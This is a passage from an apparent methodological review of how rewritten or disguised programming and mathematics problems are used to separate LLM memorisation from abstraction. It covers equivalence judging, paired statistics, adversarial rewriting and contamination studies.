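Evidence from related tasks suggests that such mistakes are common. In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models whether pairs of programs were equivalent. Half of the 2,400 pairs were, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78.0%. Models did best when only the variable names had changed, scoring up to 91.2%. When a program's structure had changed substantially, they tended to say that equivalent programs were not equivalent.

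Zhai and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4 compared optimisation models. It recognised 91.2% of equivalent pairs when the rewrite gave the objective its own variable, but only 3.3% when the rewrite added redundant constraints. It correctly rejected at least 93.6% of each kind of inequivalent pair. A judge with these error rates would wrongly reject many of the most heavily disguised rewrites. But *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* also reports 11 cases of the opposite mistake, in which GPT-o4-mini declared two programs equivalent because they looked alike or used similar algorithms, before comparing what they did.

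Studies of mathematical translation may be closer to the task of judging a rewrite, because they also involve comparing two texts. They test whether models can tell if a statement in a formal language, which a computer can check, means the same as a statement in ordinary prose. In *ReForm* (2025), models agreed with experts on 77.2% to 85.8% of 859 such pairs. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on graduate mathematics. Given a prompt with examples from the same collection of textbooks, it correctly judged about 86% of definitions and 80% of other statements. Today's best models may do better on all these tasks.

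Two judges can also disagree about whether a rewrite is equivalent. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) used the model Qwen3-32B to write new versions of mathematics problems and then to judge them. The model approved 95.8% of its own versions. When a model from another company re-checked the approved pairs, it accepted only 86% of those that were supposed to be equivalent. This gap is a reason not to let a model judge its own rewrites, although neither figure measures accuracy because nobody established which judge was right.

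A judge's errors matter more when more of the rewrites it checks are invalid. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time about valid and invalid rewrites alike. If 90 of 100 rewrites are valid, it accepts 72 valid ones and 2 invalid ones, so fewer than 3% of the accepted rewrites are invalid. If only 50 are valid, it accepts 40 valid ones and 10 invalid ones, so 20% are invalid. An adversarial rewriter is likely to produce more invalid rewrites, because changing the task is an easy way to make solvers fail.

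Zhai and colleagues get much better results by asking GPT-4 to propose a map between the solutions of the two optimisation models, rather than asking it directly whether the models are equivalent. An ordinary program then applies the map to an optimal solution and checks whether the result satisfies every constraint and is still optimal. With up to three attempts per pair, this method classified every pair correctly.

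Comparing only the optimal values would not have worked. Changing hours to minutes can alter the optimal value even though the model is equivalent, and two unrelated models both have the value zero if their objective is zero. Checking the map avoids both errors, but it is possible only because both models are already formulas, whereas a story has no constraints that a program can read.

### Gates, solvers and human readers

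Sayeedi and colleagues use programs for as much of the checking as they can. In AgentGAN, every draft has to meet these conditions:

- The reference solver reproduces the stated output of every example in the draft.
- Any constraint that the draft adds holds for all the stored inputs.
- Automatic scans find the input-output contract and limits intact, and find no name of an algorithm or complexity class.
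- A model outside the panel solves the draft and passes the basic tests.

The check on constraints would reject a draft like Roh and colleagues' palindrome example if even one stored input wasn't a palindrome.

GPT-5.6 Luna then compares the draft with the original and gives it four scores from 0 to 5. The draft needs at least 4 for being unambiguous, 4 for being complete and 3 for sounding natural. It also needs a 5 for faithfulness, which the instructions reserve for a draft that is "provably the same question". Luna comes from a different company than the model that writes the drafts, and a high score cannot make up for a failed check. This design is more careful than a single verdict from one model, but Luna's scores are the only direct check on whether the draft means the same thing as the original.

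If the outside solver reads the draft and writes a program that passes, that is indirect evidence that the draft describes the intended task, because the solver may have recognised the kernel problem. A model that knew the sublist exercise could pass this check on Yeh and colleagues' graph version while ignoring the literal wording. Requiring a passing program also removes valid rewrites that are too hard for the outside model, so a benchmark built this way may leave out some of the best-disguised problems.

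To test the gate, Sayeedi and colleagues took 20 finished statements from each of the 24 problem types, 480 in all. Three undergraduates with some experience of programming contests compared each statement with its original. They were to score it 0 if the rewrite changed the task, was ambiguous or contained an error, or if they were in doubt. A majority scored 20 statements (4.2%) as 0, of which 12 were NP-complete problems and 8 were easy ones. They judged 313 of the other 460 to be both faithful and substantially different from the original. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

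Sayeedi and colleagues removed the 20 bad statements, but no one checked most of the benchmark's 2,114 statements by hand. If the same rate holds for the rest, roughly 70 unfaithful statements remain. That contradicts their claim that the gate guarantees every rewrite keeps its answer, though they acknowledge that a rewrite may still have an unintended reading.

The true rate could be higher or lower. The annotators read the original first and did not solve the problems, so they could easily have missed ambiguities that would mislead someone new to the task. But they were also told to choose 0 when in doubt, so they may have rejected some sound rewrites.

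A more thorough audit of newly generated problems found fewer faults. In *UniCode* (2025), five expert programmers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each of 113 problems and judged 98.2% of them valid. The faults in the rest were mainly small ambiguities about the required output.

### Why running the reference solver is not enough

The reference solver can't by itself show that a rewrite is equivalent, because it doesn't depend on the story. The same is true of the old programs that Xue and colleagues ran on their new tests. If someone replaced the whole story with unrelated text and left the tests alone, the reference solver would still pass every test.

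Running the reference solver on the examples inside a rewrite is slightly more informative, since the reader sees those examples. This will reveal any example that contradicts the kernel problem, but it doesn't check the text around the examples. Suppose Yeh and colleagues' graph problem included the list 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 with k = 2 and the output 7. The solver would confirm the 7, even though the text beside it describes a count of 4. If the list were 1, 2, 3 instead, the output would be 2 under every reading, and even a careful human would find nothing wrong.

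Zhou and colleagues translate each rewritten mathematics problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and keep the problem only if Lean accepts a proof of its answer. The proof shows that the answer is right for the Lean statement, but that statement may still not match the prose. To check that it does, they ask a model three times and require it to agree every time. They acknowledge that this screens for mismatches but doesn't guarantee a match. They report that all the problems they kept have correct answers, but they define a correct answer as one that passes these checks. The method also leaves out many problems, producing a usable rewrite for 88% of the GSM8K problems and only 59% of the MATH problems.

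People make mistakes in this translation too. *ReForm* reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in one well-known benchmark, miniF2F, and in 38.5% of those in another, ProofNet.

A formal description can also be true of a program but too weak to determine its output. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, with a specification that requires only that the result be at least a. A program that always returns a would also satisfy this specification. Zeng and colleagues therefore require proof that the program satisfies the specification and that the specification allows only the program's output. Between 43% and 76% of the programs in three earlier benchmarks passed. This test checks whether the program and the specification agree with each other, but not whether either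 matches the prose.

Testing the prose requires someone to use it. A reader who has never seen the kernel problem could write a slow but simple program from the rewrite alone, and the tester could compare its outputs with the reference solver's on many small inputs. Zeng and colleagues do something similar with their formal specifications, which they translate into Python without the original description and run on the original tests. A person or model might still recognise the problem, so the translator should follow the text literally rather than guess what its author meant. For the graph problem, such a program would return 4 where the reference solver returns 7, and the tester would know that the rewrite needed to be rechecked.

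## What a difference in scores can show

Suppose a solver passes 75 of 100 kernel problems and 65 of their rewrites. The *presentation gap* is its accuracy on the rewrites minus its accuracy on the kernel problems, which here is 65% − 75%, or −10 percentage points. A negative gap doesn't by itself show that the solver relied on familiar wording, because chance, faulty rewrites, the way the rewriter selected them, and stories that are harder to read can also produce one.

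### Comparing each problem with its own rewrite

The two totals don't show which problems the solver passed. The full results might look like this:

| | Passes the rewrite | Fails the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the kernel problem | 60 | 15 |
| Fails the kernel problem | 5 | 20 |

The whole gap comes from the 20 problems that the solver passed in only one form. To find the margin of error, we can score each problem −1 if the solver passed only the kernel problem, +1 if it passed only the rewrite, and 0 otherwise. The average score is −0.10, or −10 points, and the variance is 20/100 − 0.10² = 0.19. The standard error is √(0.19/100), or about 4.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 8.5 points, so it runs from −18.5 to −1.5 points.

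*McNemar's test* uses only the 20 mixed results. If the rewrites made no difference, each mixed result would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then be about 0.04. That is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence for a real gap is fairly weak.

It would look weaker still if the tester ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of problems. The margin would grow to about 12.6 points and the interval would include zero. Pairing helps because a hard problem tends to be hard in both forms. If K is 1 when the solver passes the kernel problem and 0 when it fails, and R is the same for the rewrite, then

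Var(R − K) = Var(R) + Var(K) − 2 Cov(R, K).

Here the variance of the paired difference is 0.2275 + 0.1875 − 0.225 = 0.19. The last term is the reduction in variance from pairing, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using whenever practical.

A gap can pass a significance test even though the experiment was too small to detect such gaps reliably. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference between two models four times out of five. The same formula works for two versions of a problem. With a variance of 0.19 and a true gap of 10 points, it gives (2.80² × 0.19)/0.10², or about 149 problems. With 100 problems, the true gap would have to be about 12 points to be detected as often.

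Some mixed results come from the solver's inconsistency. If it passes a problem half the time in either form, a single attempt at each form will give a mixed result half the time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from testing one set of problems rather than another. Averaging many attempts per problem reduces only prediction noise, which is often the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a paired comparison of two typical models needs a difference of about 8 points to be significant, or 2 to 4 points with averaging.

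Several rewrites of one kernel problem also don't count as several independent problems. Suppose a tester rewrites each of 20 kernel problems five times, and the solver always gets the same score on all five versions of a problem. The 100 results then contain only as much information as 20, and the correct margin of error is √5, or about 2.2, times as wide as the one from a formula that assumes independent results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes a clustered standard error for questions that come in related groups. This matters for P2NPCBench, whose 2,114 statements all come from 24 seeds.

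### Faulty and hand-picked rewrites

These statistics assume that every rewrite is valid, but in the audit of P2NPCBench, 4.2% were invalid. Suppose a solver's true accuracy is 75% in both forms, but it fails every invalid rewrite. It will score 0.958 × 75%, or about 72%, on the rewrites and appear to drop by 3 points. Testing more problems narrows the interval but doesn't move it closer to the true gap of zero.

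A few invalid rewrites can determine whether a small study finds a significant difference. In the example above, about four of the 100 rewrites would be invalid, and about three of those would come from kernel problems that the solver can solve. Those three would be among the 15 problems it passed only as kernel problems. Without them the split is 12 to 5, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.14 instead of 0.04. So it makes sense to start by rechecking the problems where the solver passed only one version. The checker shouldn't know which version it passed, because removing only the faulty rewrites that it failed would make the solver look better than it is.

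Selection can produce a much larger error. Suppose wording makes no difference, and a solver passes any version of any problem 75% of the time. A rewriter drafts five versions of each problem and keeps one that the solver failed, if there is one. The solver passes all five versions of only 24% of problems (0.75⁵), so it scores 24% on the chosen rewrites, an apparent gap of −51 points. If it attempted the same rewrites again, it would score 75%.

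Fresh attempts remove this kind of bad luck, but not the effect of weaknesses peculiar to the models that guided the selection. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using older language models and ordinary test questions. They used each of 18 models as a separate filter to remove the questions that model made easy to answer. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filter. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. A search for rewrites that models fail could also favour ambiguous ones.

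Sayeedi and colleagues reduce the first problem by reporting results for twelve models outside the panel that guided their search. They acknowledge that some are close relatives of panel members. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, is among the twelve, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was on the panel. Even with unrelated models, such a benchmark measures performance on the hardest wording the search could find, which is likely to be worse than performance on a typical rewrite.

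### Other explanations for a drop

If the rewrites are valid and the tester chose them fairly, a large gap in scores shows that presentation affects the solver's performance, but not why. The rewrite may have removed a cue the solver needed to recall a stored solution. The table lists this explanation with four others.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The text is longer | Put the kernel problem, in its textbook wording, inside a story as long as the rewrite | The solver does as badly on this version |
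| The solver misreads the input format | End both versions with the same plain description of the format | The gap shrinks |
| The rewrite is ambiguous | Ask people who haven't seen the kernel problem to write programs from the rewrite | Their programs give different outputs |
| The story contains misleading cues | Write a second story without them | The solver does better on the second story |
| The solver has lost a recall cue | Name the kernel problem in a hint, and compare problems from before and after the model's training cutoff | The hint closes the gap, and the gap is larger for old problems |

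A plain paraphrase is also worth including. If it lowers the score as much as the story does, the loss of the exact wording probably caused the drop, rather than anything about the story.

Length should have its own control because extra text can change how a model works on a problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred additional tokens, or word pieces, shortened Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning by 18%, and still longer additions cut it by half. When models attempted 30 olympiad problems 50 times each, the extra text lowered accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones. A story could therefore lower accuracy a little on easy kernel problems and a lot on hard ones, even if it removed no recall cue.

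In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models became less accurate and reasoned at greater length as the distracting text became more similar to the question. Making the distracting text longer did not lengthen the reasoning. A story full of false hints may therefore lower accuracy in a way that a harmless story of the same length would not.

Some failures have little to do with understanding the problem. On the NP-complete problems in P2NPCBench, crashes account for 44.1% of failed test cases. Nearly half of those crashes come from malformed code, such as incomplete programs or programs with prose mixed in. A tester should compare crash rates on the kernel problems and the rewrites before attributing a gap in scores to abstraction.

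In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) show how controls can narrow down the cause of a difference in scores. They rewrote 900 mathematics and science questions in six emotional tones, such as anger and joy, while keeping the quantities the same. Accuracy across 18 models fell by 2 to 10 points. Unemotional paraphrases caused no such drop, so rewording alone was not responsible. When a model turned the emotional versions back into neutral prose, most of the lost accuracy returned. This second rewrite probably couldn't have repaired the questions if the first had corrupted them. The same check would work for stories. A model that hasn't seen the kernel problem could restate the story plainly, and the solver could then try that version.

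A hint that names the kernel problem is harder to interpret. Duchnowski and colleagues tried a hint with EHOP, and in Gick and Holyoak's experiments a hint made a very large difference to people. If the solver succeeds with the hint, it can evidently produce the right program once it knows what the problem is. But the name is also a strong recall cue, and the solver might use it either to work out a solution or to retrieve one. The hint therefore separates recognising the problem from solving it, but doesn't show whether the solution was memorised.

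Familiar material can also help a model in ways other than supplying an answer. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs tasks about real facts with tasks of the same structure about invented ones. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7% on the invented versions, but the models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake. Why familiar material helped is still unknown.

### Comparing old problems with new ones

A model's *training cutoff* is the date at which its training data ends. The model cannot have memorised the text of a problem published after that date. So the best way to test whether rewriting lowers scores by preventing recall is to rewrite problems from both before and after the cutoff, and compare how much the score drops in each group.

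The table uses invented scores to show the results that different causes would produce if the old and new problems were equally difficult and a rewrite removed the whole benefit of memorisation.

| Cause | Old kernel | Old rewrite | New kernel | New rewrite | Old gap minus new gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised statements | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | −20 |
| Rewrites are harder to read | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 0 |
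| Both | 80% | 50% | 60% | 50% | −20 |

If a model has memorised the old problems, its score should drop on rewrites of those problems but not on rewrites of new ones. If the rewrites are harder to read, its score drops on both, and subtracting the drop on new problems from the drop on old ones removes that effect.

Comparing scores on old and new kernel problems without rewriting them can mislead, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They examined forecasts by five leading models on questions that were settled only after the models' training cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four still did noticeably better on the earlier questions, a pattern that testers usually attribute to memorisation. Zhang and Stadie explain that this happens because a model knows more about events close to its cutoff. They also prove that forecasts and outcomes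 alone cannot separate this legitimate advantage from leaked answers.

One remedy is to find a second model that cannot have seen any of the answers and subtract its change in score over the same period from the first model's. Rewrites can serve a similar purpose. If the old problems are simply easier, the solver should do better on their rewrites too, so subtracting the rewrite scores will cancel much of the advantage.

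*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares models instead of problems. It reports that sorting models by whether their training cutoff came before a benchmark's release did not identify contamination. A stable effect emerged only when the models with earlier and later cutoffs overlapped in ability.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) come close to the full design in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, which tests coding agents on fixing reported bugs in real software projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without fixing the bug. On 500 tasks from well-known public projects, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. On 110 tasks created after the model's release, it was 17.27% with and without the changes. The drop was therefore 11.2 points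 larger on the tasks from well-known projects.

Memorisation would produce that pattern. The agents' behaviour also fits it, since the changes increased the number of actions per task by 76% on the old tasks and 8% on the new ones. But a score of 17.27% on 110 tasks means 19 were solved, and a loss in the same proportion as on the old tasks would have been only four or five tasks. The result also depends more on familiar code than on familiar problem statements. Rewording the bug report alone left GPT-5.4-mini's score unchanged, while renaming alone lowered it by 6.4 points.

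In *AlgoBench* (2026), the gap between scores on original and altered problems is smaller for newer problems but doesn't disappear. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024, while its score on the altered versions fell only from about 44% to 41%. The gap therefore shrank from 38.2 to 23.1 points. The benchmark tests whether models can adapt an algorithm, so the altered versions may be harder in their own right, which could explain much of the remaining gap.

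Comparing problems by date isolates only the memorisation of particular problems. A new contest problem can still contain the phrase "largest sum of consecutive numbers", and a solver may know the textbook program that goes with it. Rewriting the problem would then remove that cue, so scores on new problems could drop because the solver no longer recalls the standard algorithm.

### When the score does not drop

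A gap near zero may mean that the solver recovered the kernel problem from the story. It may also mean that the test was too small, or that the solver passed almost all or almost none of the problems in both forms. Two real effects can also cancel out. For example, a story may remove a recall cue but make the task clearer.

The rewrite may also have left enough of the original for the solver to recognise it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a more revealing pair of tests, a paraphrase and a small edit that changes the question. A solver that relies on memory may fail the paraphrase, but it may also keep giving the old answer after the edit. The second test, which works like Wu and colleagues' counterfactual tasks, can expose memorisation that survives rewording.

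### Solving problems that people cannot read

In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) tested how little of a problem a model needs to recognise it. They took 20 old problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, 20 LeetCode problems published in March 2025, and 20 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems released in 2021. They damaged each text by adding typing errors, deleting random words, or cutting off the end. Each kind of damage had ten levels, up to 1.0. Five models, all released before March 2025, then attempted the problems.

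Four researchers looked at samples and estimated what they could still understand. None thought any LeetCode problem was solvable above level 0.5, or any MATH problem above 0.4. These are opinions about readability rather than test results, so they give only a rough comparison.

| | Old LeetCode | New LeetCode | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on undamaged text | 61% | 33% | 61% |
| Damage level at which the score halved | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

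At level 0.3, scores on the old LeetCode problems were 5% lower than with the undamaged text, and scores on the new ones were 49% lower. Above level 0.7, the models solved old problems in 122 of 900 attempts and new problems in none of 900. All five models solved one old problem from the fragment "Given a signed 32-bit integ". The full task is to reverse the digits of a number, which the fragment doesn't mention.

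The new problems were harder to begin with, but that cannot explain the whole difference. If the models' successes on heavily damaged text had been proportional to their scores on undamaged text, they would have solved new problems about 65 times. But the old problems were an extreme choice. They were the first 20 in the dataset and had been public for about ten years, so they are probably among the most copied programming exercises on the web.

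Two further tests support the explanation that the models were matching fragments to familiar problems. A well-known exercise asks for the median, or middle value, of two sorted lists combined. Sendyka and colleagues wrote a similar-looking problem that asked for a separate median of each list and didn't mention sorting. All five models answered the familiar exercise instead. Another lookalike asked which of two joined lists was longer. Every model solved the original version, but when it was damaged, three models answered the median exercise and none answered the question asked.

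The mathematics results are less clear because the study had no new problems for comparison. Scores fell quickly at first, but the models still solved some problems at the highest levels of damage. Sendyka and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, but at least one of their examples has another explanation. The surviving text is "Is f(x) = 3^(x²−3)", and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "even". The function is even (f(−x) = f(x)), and a mathematician could guess that this was the question.

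A damaged problem isn't a valid rewrite, because the text no longer specifies the computation. But the study shows how much some problems would have to be reworded before models stopped recognising them. If models can recognise a famous exercise from half a sentence, a high score on a lightly reworded version is weak evidence of abstraction.

### How rewriting affects the signs of contamination

Many researchers treat a drop in scores on problems from after the training cutoff as a sign that the older problems leaked into the training data. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) asked whether that drop remains when the problems are rewritten.

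The experiment used 400 LiveCodeBench problems published between May 2023 and March 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored clearly lower on the problems published after the cutoff. OpenAI's o4-mini reworded each problem and changed its names and test values, with instructions to keep the algorithm and difficulty the same. The changes were light. In one illustration, two numbers in an array that add up to a target became two weights in a list with a given total. On the rewritten problems, neither model's scores fell clearly after the cutoff.

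The evidence for this is a plot of scores over time, not a statistical test. Changing the test values could also have introduced errors, although errors spread evenly over the period would shrink the drop rather than remove it. The trend could be flat either because scores on old problems fell, as memorisation predicts, or because scores on new ones rose.

The table shows results from a similar experiment, which used multiple-choice questions about dated news events on Wikipedia. Each figure is a model's accuracy on events after its cutoff minus its accuracy on events before it, in percentage points.

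| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | −7.59 | −1.04 | −2.65 |
| Reworded by o4-mini | −4.99 | +2.81 | −0.62 |

Rewording moved all three figures upwards, but GPT-4o-mini kept about two thirds of its drop.

In the largest experiment, Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers spanning 26 months, and gave them to eight models. Accuracy was on average 2.19 points higher after the cutoff (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). When they instead blanked out words in the papers' abstracts, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models, and by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three others tested on a related collection of papers. Filling in a missing word takes different skills from deriving a result, so the two kinds of question aren't rewrites of each other. The comparison shows that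 the form of a question affects how accuracy changes after the cutoff, but not that rewording alone is responsible.

To look for a mechanism, Zhang and colleagues studied OLMo2-7B, whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers known to be in that data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's response to each question. For the fill-in questions, the source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For the multi-step questions, it ranked first 17.5% of the time and was in the top three 25% of the time. The model had been trained on all 40 papers, so, as Zhang and colleagues stress, the lack of a drop in scores after the cutoff is not evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

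The two studies seem to conflict. Some old LeetCode problems stayed recognisable after severe damage to their text, while light rewording apparently removed models' advantage on old LiveCodeBench problems. One possible reason is that models have seen the most famous LeetCode exercises far more often. Another is that random damage leaves some distinctive fragments intact, such as an unusual time limit or a list named `nums1`, whereas a rewriter replaces names and phrases throughout. If the second explanation is right, changing the most recognisable parts of a problem matters more for hiding it than the amount of text changed.

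## Experiments in which disguise lowers accuracy

EHOP compares textbook problems with stories that contain the same data. Duchnowski and colleagues generated 850 instances of graph colouring, the knapsack problem and the travelling salesman problem, and used exact solvers to find the best solution to each. Each instance has eight versions (the textbook wording and three stories, each with and without the inversion), for a total of 6,800 descriptions.

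| Problem | Everyday stories |
|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Keeping friends in separate study groups; inviting exes to different parties; giving taekwondo opponents different warm-up rooms |
| Knapsack | Choosing which lemonade orders to fill; choosing sights to see in Paris; buying decorations on a budget |
| Travelling salesman | Ordering tasks to save set-up time; ordering exercises for variety; seating diplomats to reduce tension |

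The 850 instances are small, with 4 to 9 nodes or cities, or 4 to 24 items. Of these, 450 are random and 400 are ones that a simple greedy method gets wrong. For the knapsack problem, that method packs the items with the most value per kilogram first.

In most of the experiments, the model answers one instance directly, for example by listing the cities in order. In another set-up, it writes a Python program that states the goal and constraints as formulas and passes them to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package. Gurobi does the difficult search, so the model only has to translate the description into formulas and the result back into an answer. In both set-ups, an answer counts as correct only if it is the best possible.

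### Small gaps until the model writes code

The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on the random textbook instances. The figures in brackets are the percentage-point differences between the average for the three stories and the textbook version.

| How GPT-4o answered | Graph colouring | Knapsack | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, after seeing one solved example | 42.0% (−6.2) | 22.7% (−2.0) | 34.7% (−8.3) |
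| Step by step | 60.7% (−6.5) | 48.0% (−1.8) | 31.3% (−1.7) |
| Step by step, after seeing one worked example | 60.0% (−4.7) | 50.0% (−2.2) | 37.3% (−9.1) |
| By writing code for Gurobi | 56.0% (−43.8) | 89.3% (−7.5) | 86.0% (−37.1) |

Without Gurobi, the differences are small. Each problem has 150 random instances, so a difference of 2 points is three instances. On instances where the greedy method fails, GPT-4o, answering step by step without an example, did slightly better on the stories for graph colouring (+0.7) and knapsack (+3.6), and slightly worse for travelling salesman (−3.6).

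GPT-4o's difficulty with the search may have hidden a larger effect. The greedy method solved 98.0% of the random colouring instances, while GPT-4o solved about 60% even when it reasoned step by step. A model that can't carry out the search will fail both versions, however accurately it interprets the story. In the last row, Gurobi does the search, which may be why the gap is much larger there.

Part of that gap comes from programs that didn't run. In the taekwondo version of graph colouring, 98.7% of GPT-4o's programs failed with an error. But GPT-4o still averaged only 18% on the other two colouring stories, 38 points below its textbook score. On those stories, about half its answers obeyed the rule but used more groups or parties than necessary. Gurobi finds the best solution to whatever formulas it receives, so GPT-4o must have written the wrong formulas or misreported the result.

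Crashes can also make stories look helpful. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote code for Gurobi, 46.7% of its programs for the textbook colouring problems crashed, a higher rate than for any of the stories. It averaged 20.7 points higher on the stories than on the textbook versions.

Duchnowski and colleagues argue that description length can't explain the differences in accuracy because the versions are similar in length, but some of them aren't. With four cities, the textbook travelling salesman problem takes about 124 words and the exercise story about 251. The study-group story is better evidence for their argument, since it is only 32 words longer than the textbook version and GPT-4o's accuracy with Gurobi still fell from 56% to 26%.

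### A reasoning model and the inverted rule

DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 trained to reason at length before answering, was much less sensitive to the stories. Without Gurobi, it solved 100% of the random textbook colouring instances, 62.7% of the knapsack instances and 34.7% of the travelling salesman instances. The stories lowered these figures by 2.9, 0.3 and 12.0 percentage points.

Even the 12-point drop isn't evidence that R1 misunderstood the travelling salesman stories. On random instances in textbook or story form, every readable answer it gave was the shortest possible route, so all its failures were missing or unreadable answers. Duchnowski and colleagues read the reasoning behind 100 of R1's failures across the three problems and found that 93 had reached the limit of about 10,000 tokens. R1 therefore probably reached the limit more often on the stories, perhaps because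 they took longer to interpret.

Inverting the textbook colouring rule lowered R1's accuracy far more, by 62 points to 38%, and about half its answers broke the new rule. Disguising the inverted problem as a story raised accuracy to between 77% and 87%, and R1 then almost never broke the rule. The most likely explanation is that the words "nodes" and "color" led R1 to apply the usual rule, while a story about students or parties did not.

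GPT-4o had even more trouble, and its accuracy when reasoning step by step fell from 60.7% on textbook colouring to 1.3% on the inverted version. Duchnowski and colleagues checked whether models were solving the ordinary problem by mistake. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step after a worked example, only 10% of its failed answers to inverted problems would have been correct for the ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that misreading a word does not fully explain the failures.

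But that 10% is an average of 28.6% for graph colouring and less than 1% for each of the other two problems. When GPT-4o wrote code for Gurobi, 46.5% of its failed answers to inverted colouring were correct for the ordinary problem. Some of these matches may be coincidences, but the substitution was still common on graph colouring, where inversion lowered GPT-4o's accuracy most.

In its reasoning, R1 also often identified the problem behind a description, mentioning some form of the problem's name about 70% of the time. For the inverted textbook versions the figure was 69%. R1 often added that these were *not* the standard problem, but it didn't always follow the new rule even when it recognised the change.

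For the other models, Duchnowski and colleagues began each prompt by saying which known problem the task seemed to resemble, such as the knapsack problem. This helped in a handful of cases. With step-by-step reasoning after an example, it raised accuracy on the disguised knapsack problems above accuracy on the textbook versions. In most cases, though, the gap remained.

These models are old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparisons still show that the size of a presentation gap can depend on whether the model searches for the answer itself, writes code, or runs out of tokens.

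### Adversarial rewrites and newer models

P2NPCBench covers more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sayeedi and colleagues tested twelve models on its pairs of NP-complete and easy problems. Each model wrote one Python program per statement, and the program had to pass every test. The table compares average accuracy on the plain seeds and on the last rewrites from the adversarial search.

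| Problems | Seed | Last rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (a fast method is known) | 86.0% | 56.4% | −29.6 |
| NP-complete | 61.4% | 41.9% | −19.5 |

Accuracy fell in all twelve families and for both kinds of problem, but by very different amounts. One easy problem gives the solver a set of intervals on a line and asks for a large group that don't overlap. A simple method that works is to repeatedly choose the interval that ends first among those that still fit. The models solved 99.0% of the seeds in this family, but their accuracy was 52.3 points lower on the last rewrites.

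Another easy problem, 2-SAT, asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "this or that". Accuracy fell by 48.6 points, from 94.0%, when the problem was disguised. It fell by only 8.7 points in the NP-complete version, where each condition can have three alternatives. In graph colouring, however, accuracy fell more on the harder three-colour version (30.6 points) than on the two-colour version (15.8 points).

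Accuracy fell further on the easy problems than on the NP-complete ones, so the difference between the two classes narrowed from 24.6 to 14.5 points. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that part of the original difference came from the models' familiarity with the standard wording of easy problems. But accuracy on the easy problems also started higher, and the models lost a similar share of their successes in both classes, 34% on easy problems and 32% on NP-complete ones.

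The averages also combine very strong and very weak models. Across all the statements, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the easy problems and 68.4% of the NP-complete ones, while Gemma-3-4B solved 16.4% and 7.3%. Sayeedi and colleagues don't report each model's score on the seeds, but even if GPT-5.6 Sol solved every easy seed, its average loss over the easy statements would be only about 6 points. It may have lost more on the last rewrites, but weaker models probably account for much more of the large average drop on easy problems.

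The difference between the two classes extends to Kimi K3, which was not used in the search. It solved 87% of the easy problems and 37% of the NP-complete ones. There is no seed score to compare these results with, so they don't show whether the rewriting lowered its accuracy.

### An inconsistency in the scores

The twelve models averaged 41.9% on the last rewrites of NP-complete problems but only 35.4% on all the NP-complete statements. This is odd because if accuracy starts at 61.4% and falls to 41.9% over successive rewrites, the average over all stages should lie between those figures. The easy problems fit this pattern, with an overall average of 63.8%.

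The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two averages may weight the families differently. Six families reached the tenth round of rewriting, while the other six stopped between the third and the seventh. On all the NP-complete statements, the models averaged about 44% on the first group and 27% on the second. If 41.9% is the average at the tenth round, it covers only the six easier families, and the real drop across all twelve could be larger than 19.5 points.

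However, Sayeedi and colleagues say the comparison is between each family's seeds and its own last rewrites, which would include all twelve. The panel of four models that guided the search also averaged 41.9% on NP-complete problems. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have put the panel's figure in the wrong place.

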